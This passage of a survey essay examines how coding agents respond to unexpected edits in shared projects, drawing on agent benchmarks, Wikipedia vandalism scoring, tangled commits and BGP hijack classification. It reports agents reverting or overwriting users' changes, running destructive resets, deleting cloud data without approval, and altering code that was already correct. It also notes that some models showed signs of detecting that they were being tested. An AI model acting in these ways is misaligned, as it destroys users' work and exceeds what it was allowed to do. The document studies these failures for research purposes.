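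Some of the variation is chance. Tan and colleagues also compared the majority result of each model's three runs on each task with and without the edits. In 215 cases the model solved the task only without the edits, and in 71 cases only with them. The edits can't solve a task by themselves, although they may have helped in some of the 71 cases by drawing the agent's attention to the right lines.

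Tan and colleagues repeated the test on 25 tasks from each of two collections of longer problems, with different edits a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The average losses were 4.9 and 3.4 points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost nothing on one collection and ten points on the other, but each task was run only twice, so ten points is a difference of five runs out of 50.

### Helpful edits, silent edits and messages alone

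To test whether any interruption disrupts an agent, whatever the edit contains, Tan and colleagues replaced the wrong edit with a small part of the correct repair. For seven of the models, the average change in score was −0.1 points, compared with −7.2 for the same seven with conflicting edits. The comparison isn't exact, because the helpful edit arrived only once, and only after the agent had changed the same code. Still, it suggests that agents have trouble with the conflict rather than with somebody else changing a file. It doesn't show that they left the helpful edits alone, since an agent that deleted one and wrote equivalent code would get the same score.

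Tan and colleagues also separated the edit from the message for four of the models. The table shows the change in the percentage of tasks resolved, with up to three interventions per task.

| | GPT 5.5 | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | −2.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Edit only | −1.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
| Edit and message | −2.0 | −1.5 | −12.0 | −3.0 |

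Each figure comes from a single run of the 200 tasks, so a two-point change is four tasks, and repeated runs of one model can easily differ by that much. Only MiniMax M2.7's losses are clearly larger than that.

The silent edit is the condition most like the missing files, because the agent isn't told who changed the code or why. It lowered the four models' scores by 4.3 points on average, and adding the message increased the drop only to 4.6. If agents gave much weight to what the user said they wanted, the message should have led them to keep more of the wrong edits and fail more often. But they also learn from the message that somebody has changed the code, which should help, so the two effects may cancel out.

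### How the repairs failed

Tan and colleagues examined the 526 runs with user edits in which a model failed a task it had solved without them. In 63.3% of these runs, the conflicting behaviour from the user's edits was still active at the end. In 13.9% the agent had replaced it with other code that was also wrong, in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the problem, and in 5.5% it had made an error elsewhere in the project. GPT 5.5 assigned these labels in two independent passes, which agreed on 93.9% of the runs, and a third pass settled the rest.

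An agent may keep the user's code without having deferred to the user. In the Django task, GLM 5.1 corrected the faulty save command, ran some tests, and left the user's check in place without commenting on it. The 63.3% therefore includes agents that may have overlooked the edit, as well as agents that noticed it and either thought it correct or decided to respect it.

Models differed widely in how often they revised or removed the user's edit. Claude Opus 4.8 had done so in 79.3% of its failed runs, compared with 15.9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across the nine models, those that revised the edit more often tended to have smaller losses (rank correlation 0.80).

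This is weak evidence that challenging an edit protects against it. It comes from only nine models, and a model that is better at programming will probably be better at both spotting a wrong edit and repairing the code. The revision rates also come only from failed runs. Opus 4.8 often restored the old file and rewrote the region so thoroughly that the program could not insert the edit again, so it encountered fewer edits than the other models, which may partly explain its small loss.

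In a separate sample of 90 runs, chosen to include roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent acted against the user's last edit in 64 runs and still failed in 18 of those.

### Recognising intent and resolving a conflict

The simulated user makes every edit deliberately. Its instructions describe it as mistaken but sincere, so it resembles Austin's neighbour who takes careful aim at the wrong donkey. The form of the edits is consistent with this, since they are short and local, and some include a comment giving a reason for the change. The messages attribute the edits to the user and nearly always include a request to keep them.

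An agent therefore has little to infer about intention, and the right answer would be the same in every run. The hard part is noticing that the edit conflicts with the problem description and then writing code that removes the conflict. SWE-Touch tests whether an agent can reconcile a deliberate but wrong change with its task, not whether it can tell a deliberate change from an accidental one.

The score also assumes that an agent need not keep a wrong edit, which is debatable when the user has asked up to three times for it to stay. An agent that keeps the edit, explains that the bug will remain and offers an alternative fails the task, though many users would be happy with that response. An agent that deletes the edit without telling the user and fixes the bug succeeds, as does one that assumes every unexpected change is accidental and reverses it. An agent trained never to revert a user's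 edits would score badly, even if its users preferred it.

An agent can recognise a user's intent and still fail to resolve a conflict. In one run, on a task for Astropy, a software library for astronomers, GPT 5.5 noticed that there might be local edits, looked up exactly what had changed and set out to build on it. It judged the user's wishes correctly but still failed. In the third message, the user then made those wishes harder to follow by calling the added code redundant and attributing it to the agent.

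In another Django task, Claude Opus 4.8 mistook the user's messages for a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an outsider plants for an agent to follow. It then wrote the correct repair, but failed because it never removed the user's code, which the program had inserted three times. A developer would be unlikely to add the same lines three times, so the final file looked more like the result of a faulty tool than of a user's deliberate edits.

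Agents can also learn from an edit without accepting it as it stands. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about instructions in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. In their example, payments keep timing out and the user asks for a module that retries them. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so retrying them would charge customers twice. The user wants each order paid for once, and the request is imperfect evidence of that.

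Liu and colleagues wrote 64 tasks whose instructions had similar gaps, all of which an agent could fill by examining the project. Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instructions than with complete ones. An agent could treat the wrong Django edit as a partial instruction too. The edit suggests that the user is worried about renaming records in the wrong database, and the agent can address that worry without keeping the check.

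### When the agent's picture is out of date

In SWE-Touch's main test, the other party's change is always wrong. *SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which collaborators have updated a project correctly but the agent still relies on an older version. The paper calls an agent "out of sync" if it has missed an update, if its beliefs no longer match the project, or if work based on those beliefs fails.

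The researchers built their test cases from the histories of 21 GitHub projects. Starting from a project that passed its tests, they replaced one function with successively older versions until a test failed. The agent then had 30 turns to find the outdated function and update it to match the rest of the code. It could explore the project, propose a solution or ask a simulated colleague who knew about the update and the correct answer.

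Guo and colleagues ran seven models on 300 cases. Working alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered in 28% of them and the two Llama 3.1 models in less than 3%. These models date from 2024, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The gap between finding a problem and fixing it is more informative. In the easier half of the cases, Llama 3.3 identified the outdated function 60% of the time but repaired it only 19% of the time.

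Every agent spent less than 5% of its turns asking for help. With the colleague available, GPT-4o found the right file in 39% of cases, up from 14%, but its success rate rose only from 4% to 8%.

The updates in SyncMind all came from the projects' own histories and are assumed to be correct, so an agent could follow the right policy by always deferring to other people's changes. In SWE-Touch, the right policy would be to always override them. Neither test requires the agent to decide which policy fits each change.

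*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to requiring that decision. Two agents receive requests from different principals, so each agent's changes are deliberate and serve a legitimate purpose. In 85 of the 155 cases, the requests call for incompatible changes to the same code, though a careful programmer can satisfy both requests.

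A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied them in 62% of these conflicting cases. Two copies working at the same time, each given one request and unaware of the other copy, satisfied both in 16%. Telling an agent that another was at work made no significant difference, and letting the agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Two agents that took turns editing the same code succeeded in around half of the cases, still below the single agent's rate. An agent could recognize that another's conflicting edits were deliberate and still misjudge their purpose.

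*AgentRoom* (2026) has agents claim files and announce what they intend to do, so others have less to infer from the changes. This works only if everyone who edits the project takes part, and a person fixing something in a hurry may not.

Agents can notice something and still not act on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left complete solutions where agents would come across them. In one set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in 37% to 50%. Some may have avoided it because it looked like cheating.

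In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues changed something in the environment that a previously successful approach relied on. Their agents often saw evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause. *Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code* (2026) describes a test in which somebody has already fixed the reported bug, so the agent should do nothing. Every major agent changed the code anyway in more than a third of cases.

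### Asking or assuming

An agent that can't tell from the evidence what a user wants can often ask. Researchers have mostly studied this with vague instructions rather than unexplained changes. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, removed information from the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and let agents ask for it. In one version, a single agent wrote the code and decided when to ask. In the other version, a second agent watched the work and looked for missing information.

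With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the single agent resolved 61.2% of the tasks and the pair resolved 69.4%. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) also reports 54.8% for an agent that could not ask and 70.4% for one that had the full description from the start. The pair therefore made up nearly all of the loss caused by the vague descriptions.

Asking more questions did not produce better results. The pair running on Sonnet asked questions on 69% of the tasks, averaging three each time. A pair running on Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of the tasks, averaging nearly nine each time, and resolved the same share overall. The single Sonnet agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, when it had probably committed to an approach. An agent that finds files missing and asks about them late may already have built new work that assumes they are gone.

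Other tests suggest that agents are still poor at knowing when to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggle to tell vague instructions from complete ones, and *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents using Edwards and Schuster's approach often miss necessary questions. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), where the instruction is to "organize" a list, one model asked whether this meant sorting it, and in which order, while another sorted it in ascending order without asking.

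*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied how clearly an instruction stated the user's intention, its target and how much an action might affect, while keeping the environment and the safe action the same. Signs that an action could affect a lot only weakly influenced what agents did. Under Horvitz's rule, these signs should matter a great deal, because the threshold for acting without asking rises with the possible loss.

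An agent that does well on these tests might still handle an unexplained change badly. A user who gives a vague instruction wants something and can usually say what it is. But an agent has to notice an unexplained change before it can ask about it, and a user who ran a command in the wrong folder may not know that it changed anything.

### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to vary only whether a change was deliberate. The nearest test of accidental changes comes from work on file systems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes a file system that shows an agent which files a command changed and lets the agent undo the changes.

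YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* describes 11 tasks in which an ordinary command, such as one that builds a program, silently deletes or overwrites something. Without YoloFS, a new file system, no agent reliably prevented the damage. With it, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, they let the accidental change stand because it seemed to fit the goal.

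Together, the existing tests cover most combinations of intention and effect, but no single test compares deliberate changes with accidental ones:

| | Change helps the task or does no harm | Change harms the task |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | SWE-Touch's helpful edits, SyncMind's updates | SWE-Touch's conflicting edits |
| Accidental | No test | YoloFS's side effects |

Comparing results across these tests wouldn't show whether an agent can infer whether a change was deliberate or accidental. The deliberate changes come from other people and the accidental ones from the agent's own commands, so an agent could separate them perfectly by checking who ran the command.

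A direct test would produce the same change in two ways. In one version, a researcher deletes five old drafts because she no longer wants them. In the other, she accidentally deletes the same five files by running a clean-up command in the wrong folder. In both versions, the agent then continues with the same task and sees only the result and any traces the deletion would leave, such as an updated index or a command log.

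*The tests passed the patch still guessed* describes a small test with a similar structure. The three versions of one feature request had the same code and differed only in the evidence the agent could see. When the right policy was to ask first, four runs changed the code without asking and still passed every test. An experiment on whether agents can infer a user's intention would need to record how the agent responded to the user's edit, as well as whether its code worked.

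Several comparisons would be useful:

- In some trials, both histories would leave exactly the same traces. No agent can then do better than the base rate, and one that is 95% sure the deletion was deliberate when half the deletions are accidents is overconfident.
- In others, the experimenters would vary coherence, scope or tidiness one at a time, to measure how much each affects the agent's judgment and whether it should.
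- They would also vary how often accidents happen and tell the agent, to see whether its conclusions shift as Bayes' rule requires.
- Some accidents would be harmless and some deliberate changes harmful, so that an agent couldn't simply treat harm as a sign of accident.

The accidents would need to be realistic. Experimenters who invent them will probably make them messy, and an agent could then succeed by treating every messy change as an accident. It would be better to record people at work and ask them soon afterwards what they meant to do. That would capture some of the well-formed slips Norman describes, though it would miss the ones people never notice.

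The scoring should count the harm done by acting on a wrong judgment, as well as whether the judgment was correct. Suppose, as before, that correctly restoring files scores 1, restoring files the user wanted gone scores −20, and asking scores −0.1. Suppose also that 70 of 100 deletions are deliberate and 30 accidental, the agent classifies 90% of each kind correctly, and the user always answers promptly and correctly.

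| What the agent does | Total value |
|---|---|
| Keeps every change | 0 |
| Undoes every change | −1,370 |
| Undoes the changes it judges accidental | −113 |
| Asks about every change | 20 |
| Asks only about the changes it judges accidental | 23.6 |

With these values, an agent that is right nine times in ten does more harm by acting on its judgment than by leaving every change alone. That judgment is still useful for deciding which changes to ask about.

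## Records of human edits labelled by intention

Some shared environments record every change, and people have judged what many of the recorded changes were for. Researchers can use these judgments to test how well the form of a real change predicts the intention behind it. Wikipedia has one of the largest such records. Volunteers edit the English version about 142,000 times a day, and each edit appears immediately, before anyone reviews it. Other volunteers, called patrollers, look for harmful edits and revert them, meaning they restore the earlier version.

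### Damage and good faith on Wikipedia

Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, describe a service that scored edits to help patrollers decide which ones to check. Patrollers told the developers that they respond very differently to vandalism by people who only want to cause harm than to mistakes by people who are trying to help, who are often newcomers and need a constructive reply. ORES therefore had one model that predicted whether an edit damaged the article and another that predicted whether the editor had acted in good faith.

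The good-faith label covers both mistakes and accidents, in Austin's sense. A volunteer would probably label an edit as damaging but well meant whether the editor misremembered a date or deleted a paragraph by pressing the wrong key. The two models can therefore help separate hostile edits from honest ones, but not mistakes from accidents.

To train the models, volunteers labelled samples of edits using a form that asked whether each edit was damaging and whether it was made in good faith. The form showed the edit but not who had made it, to reduce bias against certain kinds of editors. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) reports that ORES based its predictions on lists of offensive and informal words and on information about the edit, the page and the editor.

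Such cues can mean different things in different languages. In many languages, "ha" in an article is a sign of a joke, but in Italian it means "has". Halfaker and Geiger's team removed it from the Italian list of cues after patrollers noticed that ORES was flagging ordinary grammatical corrections.

Halfaker and Geiger report test results for the English damage model on 19,445 edits, of which 743 were damaging. The model flagged 412 of the damaging edits and 713 harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of its flags were false. It was much better at ranking edits. Given one damaging and one harmless edit chosen at random, it scored the damaging one higher 92% of the time (this figure is called the AUC), compared with 50% for guessing. With a lower threshold for flagging, patrollers could skip about 88% of edits and still see three quarters of the damaging ones.

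MediaWiki's *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters* puts the accuracy of its filters for good edits at about 99%. However, 96% of the edits in the English test were harmless, so a filter that passed every edit would already have been 96% accurate.

Damaging edits made in good faith are the most like honest accidents, and they were hard to find with the two models. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Lack of intersection between damaging & goodfaith for English Wikipedia* describes a team's search for edits that were "likely" damaging and "very likely" in good faith. The team set the first filter to be right at least 60% of the time and the second at least 99.5%, and in practice no edits passed both.

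Simple arithmetic suggests one reason. Suppose an edit has a 60% chance of being damaging, and half of similar damaging edits are vandalism. The chance that the editor meant well is then at most 70% (the 40% of cases with no damage, plus half of the other 60%), which is far below 99.5%. An agent would have the same difficulty if it had to be almost certain before accepting a harmful change as an honest mistake.

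Acting automatically on the scores also caused trouble. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer's program called PatruBOT reverted every edit that scored above a threshold, which was set too low. Editors collected its errors and agreed there were too many, and an administrator blocked it. A later program does the same job with a higher threshold.

### What replaced ORES

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia's servers, has replaced ORES with a service called Lift Wing. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop* explains that the old models also run on Lift Wing, but that Wikimedia offers new models, called Revert Risk, to replace them. The new models predict only whether somebody will revert an edit.

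Wikimedia made the change partly to cover more wikis. In a mailing-list discussion in September 2023, Chris, from Wikimedia's machine learning team, wrote that the old approach needed a separate model for each wiki and had reached only about 33 of some 330. His colleague Luca Toscano added that most of the old models were trained on years-old data. Wikimedia has since extended Revert Risk to wikis that never had the older models, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*.

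Halfaker objected in the same discussion that the new models no longer separate intentional from unintentional damage, and that a revert is a poor sign of either. He also had preliminary results in which Revert Risk did significantly worse than the old models at helping patrollers on English Wikipedia. Toscano replied that users who had switched were very happy with it. Both may be right, because a patroller who only wants to find edits to remove doesn't need to know why somebody made them. But an agent deciding whether its principal wanted a change can't learn that from a forecast that somebody will undo it.

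### The edit's form and the editor's history

Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues tested how much each kind of information helps predict reverts. They trained models on edits in 47 languages and compared them with ORES in the languages ORES covered. The table shows the AUC for all editors and for anonymous editors only.

| Information used | All editors | Anonymous editors |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the editor is anonymous | 0.75 | 0.50 |
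| ORES | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Size and type of change | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Size and type of change, and its wording | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Size and type of change, and the editor | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| All of these | 0.88 | 0.79 |

A model given no information about the editor reaches 0.84, so the form of an edit is clearly informative. A single fact about the editor, with no information about the edit, is enough to reach 0.75. For anonymous editors, information about the person hardly helps, and the wording of the change adds more than it does across all editors. An agent that can't tell who changed a file is in a similar position, and should expect to do worse than one that can.

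The results were similar on Wikidata, a database of facts that volunteers also edit. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, found that a model using only the content of edits did about as well as one using only information about the editor and the circumstances. Combining the two worked best, with an AUC of 0.924.

Their figures are also relevant to coherence. People reverted 11% of edits that only added information, 29% of those that changed existing information, 35% of those that removed it and 36% of those that combined these. Mixed edits were hardly more likely to be reverted than plain removals. Most removals were kept, so an agent that restored everything it found missing would usually be wrong in a place like Wikidata.

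A model can also give too much weight to who made an edit and too little to the edit itself. Halfaker and Geiger's team had ORES rescore a set of edits as if newcomers or anonymous editors had made them all. An early version flagged nearly all of them as damaging, while a later version could still distinguish good edits from bad ones. In one example, its estimated probability that an edit was damaging rose from 6.1% to 8.8% when ORES treated the editor as anonymous.

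How people produce the labels affects these comparisons. The volunteers who labelled edits for ORES couldn't see the editor, so they had to judge good faith from the edit alone. This probably makes an edit's form look more informative about intention than it is. Patrollers usually can see the editor. If they revert the same edit more readily when the editor is anonymous, anonymity will predict reverts in a model trained on them.

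### Commits that mix purposes

Programmers save their work in commits, which are sets of changes recorded together, usually with a short message. Making a commit is deliberate, so if deliberate changes were always coherent, each commit would have one purpose.

Many commits mix unrelated purposes. Kim Herzig and Andreas Zeller introduced the term "tangled changes" for these. In their 2013 study, they classified commits by hand from the histories of five Java projects, each covering at least 50 months. *ChangeBeadsThreader* (2020) reports that they found more than 15% of bug-fixing commits to be tangled, and that as a result at least 16.5% of source files were wrongly associated with bug reports.

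Later counts are similar or higher. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) describes one study that found 297 tangled commits among 1,296 bug fixes, and another that found 78 among 453 commits. In a third study it describes, researchers picked out 63 suspicious commits from 2,000 and checked them by hand. They confirmed 27 as tangled and 23 as not tangled, but the other 13 had no clear answer, so even people who can read all the code can't always tell how many purposes a change had.

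Incoherence is therefore weaker evidence of an accident than it might seem. Suppose that one deliberate change in six mixes purposes, that six accidental changes in ten look mixed, and that nine changes in ten are deliberate. The probability that a mixed change was deliberate is then:

(0.9 × 1/6) / (0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 71%

An agent comparing a folder on Monday evening and Tuesday morning should expect to see intentions mixed together even more than in commits. A programmer chooses where one commit ends and the next begins, but the agent's snapshots aren't timed to separate one job from another. If a researcher did four separate jobs overnight, the agent sees their results as a single change.

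The same figures matter when judging the scope of a change. If a commit's message mentions one bug but the commit touches ten files, the changes to the extra files are often other work that the programmer saved at the same time, though they may look like damage from a careless command.

The agent can try to separate the purposes before judging any of them. Herzig and Zeller's group built the first program to do this automatically. Later methods use several kinds of evidence:

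- Dependencies show which changes need each other. If somebody renames a function, every file that uses it has to change too, so thirty altered files may serve one purpose.
- Timing and testing show which changes the programmer worked on together. *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes* (2015) uses the time of each small edit and records of when the programmer ran tests.
- Language models can suggest what each change was for. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) describes Atomizer, which has agents infer the purpose of each change and then check whether the changes in a group share it.

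None of these methods is enough alone. Methods that follow code dependencies can separate a new feature from its documentation, even though the two serve one purpose. Language-model methods can attribute a purpose to a change that had none, as plan recognition can. Untangling is still useful to an agent, because the agent can then accept four parts of a change as deliberate and ask about the fifth.

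### Typing errors and attacks in internet routing

Internet routing allows a more direct comparison between accidents and hostile acts. The internet consists of many separately run networks, each with its own number. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to. Other networks mostly trust these announcements, so a network that announces somebody else's addresses can receive traffic meant for those addresses, whether its operator planned this or mistyped a number.

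Cho, Fontugne and colleagues, in *BGP hijacking classification* (2019), sort false announcements into four classes:

- Typing errors in an address or a network's number. In 2016 an operator typed 191.86.129.0 instead of 191.96.129.0 and so announced another network's addresses.
- Prepending mistakes. Operators sometimes repeat their own number in a route to make it look longer and less attractive. One who wants three copies may type the number followed by "3", and network 3 then appears to own the addresses.
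- Origin changes, in which a network announces addresses that belong to another.
- Forged paths, in which a network leaves the true owner in place but invents a connection to it.

Cho and colleagues treat the first two as probable human error and the last two as more likely to be malicious. Their program uses five features. One counts the keystrokes separating the announced addresses from addresses the network owns, or the network's number from the victim's. Another detects the pattern left by a prepending mistake. Two more indicate whether a little-used network has appeared in an unlikely place on the route, and the last records whether two networks claim the same addresses.

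The program correctly classified 67 of 70 labelled events (95.71%). It classified each event after being trained on the other 69.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 36 events labelled as errors, 35 came from a list of alarms that the researchers searched for signs of error, such as addresses close to the network's own. The program also uses closeness as a feature, so its success partly shows that it recovered the rule used to label the events. The researchers also used one independent sign, the operator's quick withdrawal of the announcement. This is better evidence of an accident because it reflects what the operator did on seeing the result, though an attacker may also stop quickly.

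Cho and colleagues then ran the program on 2,418 alarms from a monitoring service. About nine in ten were plain origin changes, though the reported shares differ slightly between the summary and the results. *ARTEMIS* (2018) notes that such changes can come from either an attack or a misconfiguration. The program therefore recognises a few accidents with a distinctive form but leaves most cases unsettled.

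Some accidents have a distinctive form. *BGP Typo* (2023) lists missing, extra and swapped digits as common errors, which are recognisable because we know how people mistype. An agent could use the same idea in a shared folder. If a colleague has been emptying folders called "run-11" and "run-12" and the contents of "run-31" disappear, the agent can check whether "run-13" is still full, which would suggest that the colleague swapped the digits.

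An attacker could imitate a typing error. Cho and colleagues calculate that about 160 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses are one keystroke from a given address, and conclude that the chance of fooling their program this way is negligible. But that calculation assumes the attacker picks an address at random, and one who wanted to seem careless would pick one of the 160. The program is protected mainly because most attackers want a particular victim, whose addresses are probably not among those 160.

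As on Wikipedia, a record of past behaviour can help show whether a change was deliberate when the form of the change doesn't. Testart, Richter and colleagues (2019) found in *Profiling BGP Serial Hijackers* that many reported attacks involve networks that take over others' addresses repeatedly, in some cases for years. An operator who keeps doing this is probably not mistyping.

### Labels from people who could not see the intention

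In all three settings, most of the labels come from outside observers who judged a change by its traces. If they label every tidy deletion deliberate and every messy one accidental, a program that uses only tidiness will match their labels every time, even if tidiness has nothing to do with what people intended.

Outsiders are also often unsure. An experienced editor who reviewed 1,000 Wikidata edits for Trokhymovych and colleagues couldn't say whether to keep or revert 245 of them. The researchers chose edits from across the range of scores, so the sample probably contained more hard cases than usual. They left these 245 out of the test, which removes the edits that a program would probably find hardest too.

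The same project discarded evidence that would be useful here. Before training, the researchers removed edits that editors had reverted themselves and edits from "edit wars", in which people repeatedly undo each other's work. Together these made up 57.7% of reverted edits. Removing them was sensible for a project about vandalism, since people who undo their own edits are seldom vandals. But when someone deletes a paragraph and restores it a minute later, that is strong evidence that the deletion was accidental.

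Self-reverts would be imperfect labels for accidental edits, because people sometimes undo deliberate edits after changing their minds or trying something out. A collection of self-reverts would also leave out the slips people don't notice, which are the accidents an agent is most likely to find still in place.

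## What deployed agents do when they find unexpected changes

Coding agents in everyday use often work on files that their users are also editing. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public GitHub projects. The developers had all installed Entire, a tool that saves each session and, whenever somebody commits code, works out which lines the agent wrote and which a person wrote.

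People wrote all the committed code in 25.0% of sessions, and people and agents both contributed in another 33.9%. In the remaining 41.1%, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code.

These figures measure how often people and agents work on the same project, but not how often an agent finds an edit it didn't expect. For example, in many of the sessions where people wrote all the code, the user may have asked the agent a question and then written the code after the agent finished.

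### What happens to the agent's own lines

An agent may also return to a file and find its own work gone. To measure this, Baumann and colleagues took each file as it was before the agent touched it and replayed the agent's edits in order. They tagged each line as the agent's or already there, then checked which of the agent's lines were in the commit.

Of the agents' lines of code, 59.4% survived and people deleted 29.8%. In a check of 100 deletions, the code did not reappear in any form in 92 cases, so most of the missing code had not just been moved. An agent that finds its lines missing therefore has good reason to suspect that the user didn't want them.

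But "deleted by a person" here means only that a line was in the agent's last version and not in the commit. The analysis has no separate category for lines removed by a formatter (a program that automatically rearranges code to a standard layout) or by a second agent, and it doesn't show whether a person meant to delete the line. An agent would most need these records when it and a person are editing the same file simultaneously, but Baumann and colleagues warn that the records may be inconsistent in that case.

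The sample is also unusual. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project, about 69% involve Claude Code, and all the developers chose to share their logs. If a user discards everything the agent did, the session isn't in the data, so the worst conflicts are probably missing.

Agents seldom ask before acting, and users often object to what they do. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it or pushed back in 50.2% of their prompts. Some users explicitly undid the agent's work and asked for a different approach. Such a request shows that the user reversed the work deliberately, which might not be clear from the reversal alone.

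Logs of coding-agent sessions could provide better labels for whether a change was deliberate than outside observers can. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines early SWE-chat data with sessions exported by another tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions. Each log contains the user's prompts and the agent's responses and actions in order, so researchers could look for unexpected changes and check what the user later said about each one.

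### Training an agent to leave edits alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the models behind the company's coding agent, Codex, were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across a user's edits during a task. The card doesn't give the size of the increase or explain it.

This may be because the easiest ways to undo a mistake affect everyone's work. The card lists several dangerous commands that can follow from a simple instruction such as "reset the branch". One returns a project's files to their last commit and discards all uncommitted edits to them, whoever made them. An agent that finds the code in an unexpected state might run this command to get back to a version it understands, erasing an hour of the user's work.

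To address this, OpenAI added a simulated user during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and OpenAI rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. The scores below come from successive OpenAI system cards, including the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Higher scores are better.

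| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |

The scores rose after OpenAI introduced the training, but they were already rising, and the models differ in many other ways. None of these cards compares the same model with and without the simulated user. The largest increase came with GPT-5.3-Codex. For that model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also describes new instructions in the Codex command-line program for the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Some of the improvement may have come from these instructions.

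GPT-5.6 Sol's slightly lower score is hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra cautionary prompts, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. A model that scores 0.83 without such prompts may have learned more than one that scores 0.88 with them.

Leaving the user's work alone is also easier than finishing the task without disturbing it. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score for avoidance. When the test required agents to leave the user's data intact and complete the task, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 0.44, so only about half of the runs that left the data intact also completed the task.

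The reward depends on whether the agent reverted the edit, not on whether a real user would have wanted the edit to stay, and this limitation doesn't show up in the scores. If one in ten of the simulated edits had been a slip, the same reward would have taught the agent to leave the slips in place. Teaching a model to tell deliberate edits from slips would require a simulated user who sometimes runs a command in the wrong folder, and a reward for noticing the slip and asking about it.

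Even so, this kind of training doesn't seem to make models accept every wrong edit. GPT-5.5 has one of the highest scores in the table, yet the wrong edits in SWE-Touch lowered its performance by only about one percentage point.

### Telling its own work from the user's

When an agent has to undo its work, for instance because a user asks it to remove everything it added, it needs to know which changes are its own. OpenAI tested this with long tasks in which a simulated user had also been working in the same folder. The agent had to revert its own changes and leave the user's intact.

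| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids destructive actions (first test) | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Preserves the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Reverts its own work perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the three models on the first test but lowest on both measures in this one. A model can evidently learn not to revert a user's edits without learning to recognise them. It can pass the first test by reverting nothing, but this test requires it to work out who made each change. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 specifically for this, and it still preserved the user's work only about half the time.

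Long tasks make this harder because an agent may no longer have a full record of what it did. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, works across several context windows (each holding the text a model can take in at once) by compressing what came before. If the compressed version omits the fact that the agent created a temporary file hours earlier, the agent may mistake the file for the user's.

Newer results from OpenAI are better, but they measure something different. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, in applications such as email and project management. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of the relevant tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. When the models also had a policy telling them when to get the user's approval, as they do by default, neither took a destructive action.

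OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks with both models. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra. However, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. These results suggest that destructive behaviour has become rarer, but they don't show how well Astra can tell a user's edits from its own.

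### A presumption in place of a judgment

OpenAI's written instructions for Codex have included three rules about changes that the agent did not make:

- Treat changes of unknown origin as the user's, and don't revert them.
- Ignore changes that are unrelated to the task.
- If unexpected changes appear during the work, stop and ask the user.

The first rule is a presumption, a conclusion that the agent adopts by default instead of inferring it from the evidence. The agent only has to know that it didn't make a deletion itself, so it doesn't have to judge whether the deletion was coherent, tidy or in proportion to its purpose.

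There is a good argument for such a rule. In the earlier scoring example, an agent that was right nine times in ten still did worse by acting on its judgment than by keeping every change. The rule is also easy to check, and users can predict what the agent will do. But its drawbacks depend on what actually made the change.

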